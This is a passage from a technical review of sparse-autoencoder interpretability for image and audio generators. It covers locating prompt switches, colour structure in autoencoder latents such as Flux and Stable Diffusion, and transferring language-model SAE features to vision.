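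They then tested whether the features reveal when the prompt was switched. They took 290 prompt pairs from RIEBench, switched from one prompt to the other at one of four known points, and trained a classifier to identify the point from the change in the features. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 0.25.

| | ReSAE | One SAE on raw trajectories | A separate SAE for each point, on residuals | One SAE shared by all points |
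|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with all features | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| Accuracy with five features | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Explained variance, activations | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Explained variance, residuals | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

Separate SAEs do best with all features because each feature belongs to one point, so the list of active features already gives the time. ReSAE can follow a feature from one point to the next, which separate SAEs can't, but its design makes it reconstruct the activations less accurately.

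Earlier switches also change the picture more, so a classifier could guess when the switch happened from the size of the change. With this clue removed, ReSAE's accuracy rose to 0.54, while the accuracy of the SAE on raw trajectories fell to 0.27. A classifier using the activations directly reached 0.60, so ReSAE's features keep most of the timing information.

On a second generator, DiT-XL/2, ReSAE located a switch more accurately than a TIDE-style SAE. With five features, ReSAE scored 0.62 and the TIDE-style SAE scored 0.54, where chance is 0.33. When the size of the change was removed, the two were level on five features. Both comparisons cover one layer and use only one trained SAE of each type.

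Switching the prompt gives this test a known answer, which Paek and colleagues did not have when they followed DiffRhythm's unfinished latents. Audio researchers could check their own features the same way, by switching prompts as Baoueb and colleagues did.

### A patch is not a word

The evidence so far comes from activations, but the method of Paek and colleagues would start from an image autoencoder's latents. The four premises apply differently to latents.

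Like audio frames, image latents have no natural units of meaning. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, each position in the latent covers 8 by 8 pixels, so a 512 by 512 pixel image has 4,096 positions. An area that small might show part of a whisker or a piece of sky, and few people could tell which without seeing the rest of the image.

Larger patches don't solve the problem. *Beyond Semantics* (Ro, Choi and Kim, 2026) cropped each picture twice, one patch apart, and compared where SAE features in CLIP fired in the area that both crops shared. Some features stayed with the same piece of the picture. Others moved unpredictably, although the pixels were identical, because they carried information about the whole image. A feature labelled "dog" could respond to fur in one patch or to the presence of a dog anywhere in the picture, and readers can't tell which from the label alone.

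Sparsity is harder to judge for latents, partly because they are small. A position in Stable Diffusion 1.5's latent has only four numbers. Even one active feature creates an interference of √(1/4) = 0.5, so there is hardly any room for superposition. Flux's autoencoder produces 16 numbers per position, and the generator groups positions in blocks of four, so each block has 64 numbers, as many as a DiffRhythm frame. An SAE on these blocks would face roughly the same constraint as the SAEs of Paek and colleagues, which sometimes used more active features than the latent had dimensions.

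Features are easier to name from pictures than from audio. A person can look over ten pictures in a few seconds, but ten ten-second clips take 100 seconds to hear. A coloured overlay also shows where in a picture a feature fired, while Singh and colleagues' listeners had nothing to show them where it fired among the 500 or so tokens in each clip.

Even so, *CASL* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) argues that labelling a feature by its strongest examples "breaks down in vision settings", because the things in a picture tend to occur together. A smile changes the mouth, cheeks and eyes at once, so a feature that fires on smiling faces could represent any of these. The labelling results for Flux show that the claim is too strong in general, but features like this one are still ambiguous.

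### How image latents store colour

Brightness and hue are the closest visual counterparts to loudness and pitch. Software can measure them in any patch, and several studies show that image latents represent them in an orderly way.

*The Latent Color Subspace* (Pach, Bader and colleagues, 2026) encoded 400 plain-coloured images with Flux's autoencoder and averaged each image's latents. Three directions accounted for all the variance. Lightness varies along one. Hue forms a circle in the plane of the other two, and saturation is the distance from the circle's centre. The layout resembles the pitch helix, with lightness in place of pitch height and hue in place of pitch class.

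The circle also appears in Stable Diffusion. *Color encoding in Latent Space of Stable Diffusion Models* (Arias, Solà and colleagues, 2025) reports a circular correlation of −0.69 between a picture's hue and its angle in the latent. The correlation is negative because the two angles run in opposite directions.

Plain images are an easy case, since they vary only in colour. In *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications*, Santamaria, Wang and colleagues (2026) used natural images and five autoencoders, from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to FLUX.2. They added a constant to one channel of the latent at every position and decoded the result. Small changes shifted the picture's colour in a consistent direction and left its structure almost intact, while larger ones also altered edges and textures.

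In small autoencoders with three channels, one channel controls brightness and the other two control opponent colours, roughly red against green and blue against yellow. In larger latents, a single channel seldom corresponds to a single colour quality, but the researchers recovered the same three axes by measuring how each channel changes the colours of seven reference objects. They relate this to the statistics of natural images, whose colours vary mainly along these axes.

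Pach and colleagues place a hue between two of their six reference hues using the formula given earlier for a pitch between two neighbouring SAE features. An SAE could therefore reproduce the hue circle exactly with six evenly spaced features, two active at a time, and each would have an obvious name, such as "cyan".

But researchers can already control colour without an SAE. Pach and colleagues shift Flux's latents towards a target colour during generation, using only the eight reference points that define their colour space (six hues, black and white). On a standard test of coloured objects, Flux produced the right colour 9 per cent of the time with no colour in the prompt, 72 per cent with the shift, and 79 per cent when the prompt named the colour. For precise shades, the shift was more accurate than the prompt, with an average hue error of 14 degrees when it was applied only to the object,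 compared with 30 degrees for prompting.

Santamaria and colleagues trained a small network to calculate how far to move along their three axes. With Flux, their method produced 81 per cent of the requested shades correctly on one set of colours, compared with 52 per cent for an earlier method. On a second set, their method scored 43 per cent and the earlier one 48 per cent. Large shifts sometimes distorted the object, because colour and structure aren't fully separate in the latent.

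### Reading colour from unfinished latents

The Flux study also deals with a problem that Paek and colleagues left open, which is that noise in unfinished latents can distort the readings. Pach and colleagues first correct for the step. From 26 generated pictures of plain walls, they compute the average position $\alpha_t$ and the average spread $\beta_t$ of the colour coordinates at each step $t$, then convert the coordinates $c$ to the scale of the final step, 50:

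$$\hat{c} = \frac{c - \alpha_t}{\beta_t}\,\beta_{50} + \alpha_{50}$$

On the CIEDE2000 scale, where a difference of about 1 is barely visible, the correction had an error of 9 for the average colour of the walls at step 10, compared with 23 when the autoencoder's decoder turned the unfinished latent into a picture. But the same 26 pictures were also used for the correction. On ordinary pictures of objects, both methods had an error of 13 at step 10, and by step 30 the decoder's error was 6, compared with 11 for the correction. The correction makes early colour readable with almost no computation, though less accurately than the test on walls suggests. Audio researchers could compute the same two statistics for pitch and loudness.

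### Objects and layout

Colour is only a small part of what people want to know about a picture. No formula turns a patch into a number for "dog", and "a cat to the left of a dog" describes a relation between distant patches. An SAE that receives one latent position at a time can't represent that relation. Melody and form in music pose the same problem, because no single frame contains them.

Object labels can come from a segmentation model, much as protein labels came from Swiss-Prot, or from a model that compares pictures with text, such as CLIP. In the study closest to the audio method, He and colleagues trained an SAE on the innermost activations of U-Net generators, then learned a linear map from its features to an edit for each named concept, such as smiling. They used CLIP during training to check whether the edit had the intended effect. They then kept only the features with the largest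 weights and tested the edit.

The score divides the change in the intended attribute by the average change in the other attributes. The table compares the SAE-based method with Asyrp, which learns edits in the same kind of activations without an SAE.

| Attribute | With the SAE | Asyrp |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 4.47 | 3.20 |
| Big nose | 1.06 | 0.94 |
| Young | 1.82 | 1.69 |
| Beard | 2.16 | 1.74 |

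The SAE version does better on all four, but the scores vary widely between pictures, with a spread of 2.3 around the figure for smiling. The edit also uses the new linear map instead of the SAE's decoder directions, so it doesn't show that those directions represent smiles or beards. Because the SAE's input comes from the generator's network, the study provides little evidence about latents.

### The missing test

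The full audio method has apparently not been tested on image or video latents. Some studies have applied SAEs to the activations of image generators, and others have examined colour in latents without SAEs. Testing the full method would take little more than combining these two approaches.

A researcher could encode a large set of photographs with Flux's autoencoder, train an SAE on the latents, and measure the lightness, hue, saturation and contrast of the pixels under each position. Natural photographs are important because plain images would hide the overlap between colour and structure. The researcher would have to exclude nearly grey patches from the hue measurements, since grey has no hue, just as many drum sounds have no pitch.

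Probes on the SAE features then need to outperform probes on the raw latents, a comparison that Paek and colleagues didn't report for audio. This will be hard for lightness and hue, because a linear probe can divide a line into bins for lightness and a circle into sectors for hue, giving each hue a score that is highest in its own direction.

A linear probe cannot always separate saturated colours from grey. If grey is at (0, 0), a strong red at (1, 0) and an equally strong cyan at (−1, 0), any linear score for grey is the average of the scores for red and cyan. A linear probe that classifies both as saturated must therefore classify grey as saturated too. An SAE with one feature for red and one for cyan avoids this problem, because the two activations sum to 1 for either colour and to 0 for grey.

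A probe on SAE features would therefore probably predict saturation better, but so might a probe on the features of an SAE with a random, frozen encoder. As with audio, the test needs that control and a small nonlinear probe on the raw latents.

Two further measurements would show whether the SAE adds anything. The first, sparse probing, would test whether the SAE had concentrated hue or contrast in a few features. For the second, the researcher could change one property through the SAE, make the same change with the direct method of Pach and colleagues, and measure all the other properties in the decoded picture both times. If the SAE needed thousands of features to match three known axes, it would describe colour poorly.

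The features that match none of the measured properties would be more interesting. A vision model could caption the pictures that activate them, and people could check the captions. If many of these features represented recognisable things such as fur, foliage or brickwork, the SAE would have found something that a list of measurements leaves out. This is easier to test with pictures than with sound, because people can check the captions much faster.

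For video, a researcher would add motion, which software can estimate for every pixel. The direction of motion is like hue and its speed is like saturation, so direction should be easier to read with a linear probe than speed.

### Carrying a language model's features over to vision

In *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026) reuse an SAE trained on a language model instead of training one on visual data. Its features already have labels, and they train the visual input to fit the SAE.

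Their system answers questions about pictures. A vision encoder turns a picture into vectors, a linear projector translates these into the language model's space, and the language model writes the answer. Only the projector learns. Its usual training loss rewards correct text, and the researchers add a term for how badly the language model's SAEs reconstruct the visual activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{l \in M}\lVert \mathrm{SAE}_l(e^l) - e^l\rVert_2^2$$

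Here $e^l$ is a visual activation at layer $l$, and $M$ is the set of layers where the term applies. The term is small only when the projector produces vectors that the text features can reconstruct.

At each layer, another language model then checked whether any of the three most active features had a label that matched something in the picture. With the added term, the match rate was about three times as high on average for Gemma-2-2B with the vision encoder DINOv2. The test is fairly lenient, since only one of the three labels has to match, and the match can be anywhere in the image.

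A stricter test is whether the patch that activates an object's feature lies on the object. The patch did so 93 per cent of the time with DINOv2 but only 20 per cent with CLIP. The researchers attribute the difference to training, because CLIP learns to match whole pictures with captions, a task that depends little on where things are.

They also edited the patches that cover an object, for example by subtracting the direction for "cat" or adding the one for "dog". A judge scored the model's new description from 0 (the edit failed) to 2 (the edit worked and the description contained no other invented details).

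| Method | Removing an object | Replacing an object |
|---|---|---|
| Best SAE trained on visual data | 1.06 | 0.99 |
| DINOv2, without the added term | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| DINOv2, with the added term | 1.43 | 1.46 |
| CLIP, without the added term | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| CLIP, with the added term | 0.40 | 0.18 |

With DINOv2, text directions clearly change what the model reports about a particular place in the picture, but with CLIP, the added term made the edits slightly worse. When an edit removes an object, the language model tends to describe something else in its place. After the researchers removed a cat from a couch, the model described a person sitting there.

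These results are weaker evidence for shared concepts than they may seem, because the training imposes most of the agreement. Without the added term, visual activations in the Gemma models came to resemble text activations only in the last layers, and in Llama-3.1-8B they never did. The success of a linear projector shows that DINOv2's information about cats and dogs can be translated into the language model's directions without much distortion, but not that DINOv2 itself uses the same features.

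Evidence from other models is mixed on how much modalities share features without such training. Templeton and colleagues' Golden Gate Bridge feature responded to photographs as well as text, but only 4 per cent of the CosyVoice3 features at layer 20 responded to both text and speech.

Using features from a text SAE also limits what a researcher can find. Kravets and colleagues note that a visual concept with no counterpart in the text SAE may activate a broader feature instead. An unusual texture would then be labeled as something more familiar, and the same would happen to a timbre that has no name.

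Their system also describes pictures rather than generating them. Flux would be a good place to look for shared features in a generator, because words and image patches pass through the same transformer. Shabalin and colleagues think its text and image representations probably share features. Comparing SAEs trained separately on the text and image activations would test this without a training term that forces the SAEs to agree.
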